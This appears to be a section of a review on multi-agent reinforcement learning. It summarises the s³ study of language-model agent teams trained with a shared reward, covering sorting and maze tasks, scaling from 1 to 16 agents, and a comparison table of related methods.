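In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language models that work in parallel and decide for themselves when to send or read messages. Each team had four agents during training and was then tested with 1 to 16, without retraining. This tests something different from the escort experiments, in which each team size was trained separately.

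Every agent receives the same team reward:

$$R=S\Big(1-0.25\,\min\Big(1,\frac{\sum_i|\tau_i|}{NL}\Big)\Big)$$

$S$ is 1 if at least one agent gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens that agent $i$ generated, and $L$ is each agent's token allowance. A successful team that uses half its total allowance receives a reward of 0.875 whether it has 4 agents or 16, so the scale of the reward does not depend on team size.

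The formula also keeps the reward for saving tokens, which is easier than solving the problem, from dominating. A team could save the most tokens by giving up, but because the token penalty applies only to successful teams, any success earns at least 0.75 and any failure earns 0. Training compares eight teams' attempts at the same problem, without a critic, and gives every token a team's members produce the same advantage.

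In one task, each agent holds a private number and the team has to return the full sorted list. Teams of four succeeded 93 per cent of the time when trained on the team reward, but 13 per cent when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. Sending a number helps only the other agents. Under individual rewards, more and more agents read their teammates' messages before sending their own number, and many eventually sent nothing. With the team reward, about 80 per cent of teams settled on one broadcast per agent.

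The task gets harder as agents are added, for the same reason as the lifting game. If each transfer of a number succeeds with probability $q$, one agent in a team of $N$ obtains the full list with probability $q^{N-1}$. For $q=0.9$, that is 73 per cent with 4 agents and 21 per cent with 16. With eight agents, the trained teams succeeded more than 20 times as often as teams trained to imitate successful attempts, a ratio that is large partly because the imitating teams almost never succeeded at that size. The advantage lasted up to 12 agents, and every method struggled at 16.

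The second task was to find the exit of a maze of rooms, which any agent can do alone. Individual rewards worked about as well as the team reward. Messages still helped teams of four, whose success fell by 19 percentage points without them. Agents that could communicate repeated nearly half as much of each other's search as agents that could not. With six agents, the swarm beat six separately trained agents working alone by about 7 points. That lead shrank in the largest teams because enough independent searchers nearly always find the exit.

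Jha and colleagues measured coordination more directly than the other studies did, using message patterns and overlap between searches. Their agents also depended on each other, unlike those in the nine-agent test described earlier. But the researchers trained each version only once. Their six random seeds vary the test episodes, so the results do not show how much the outcome would change if training were repeated.

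### Comparing the studies

The escort and swarm experiments are relevant to reward imbalance because the choice of reward signal determined whether agents learned to work together. The grid study covers one part of the problem, how to weight two rewards against each other. DG-PG and the two generative policies provide evidence only about scale. The table also includes Alon and Zhou's drone experiments, which concern imbalance between agents.

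| Method | Split of the value estimate | Team sizes | Coordination measure | Result as the team grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Lead Critic | By agent and group | 3, 5, 8 | None beyond return and episode length | Highest return at every size; the single critic did little but avoid crashes with 8 |
| Critic per drone | By agent | 2 to 14 | Evenness of rewards, flight paths | Lead over a single critic peaked at 6 |
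| DG-PG | None; adds guidance from a model | 2 to 1,500 | None beyond return | Lead over MAPPO widened from 2 to 10; no MAPPO results at the largest sizes |
| OMAD (diffusion) | None | 3, 4, 10, 20 | None beyond return | Second at 10, last at 20 |
| OMAF (flow) | None | 10, 20 | None beyond return | Best mean at both sizes, within noise at 20 |
| Consensus on multipliers | By agent, with a shared price | Up to 1,000 | Shared limit and each agent's demand both met | Held up, for agents that do not affect each other directly |
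| s³ swarm | None; no critic | Trained at 4, tested at 1 to 16 | Joint success, message patterns, search overlap | Information sharing kept its lead up to 12 and struggled at 16 |
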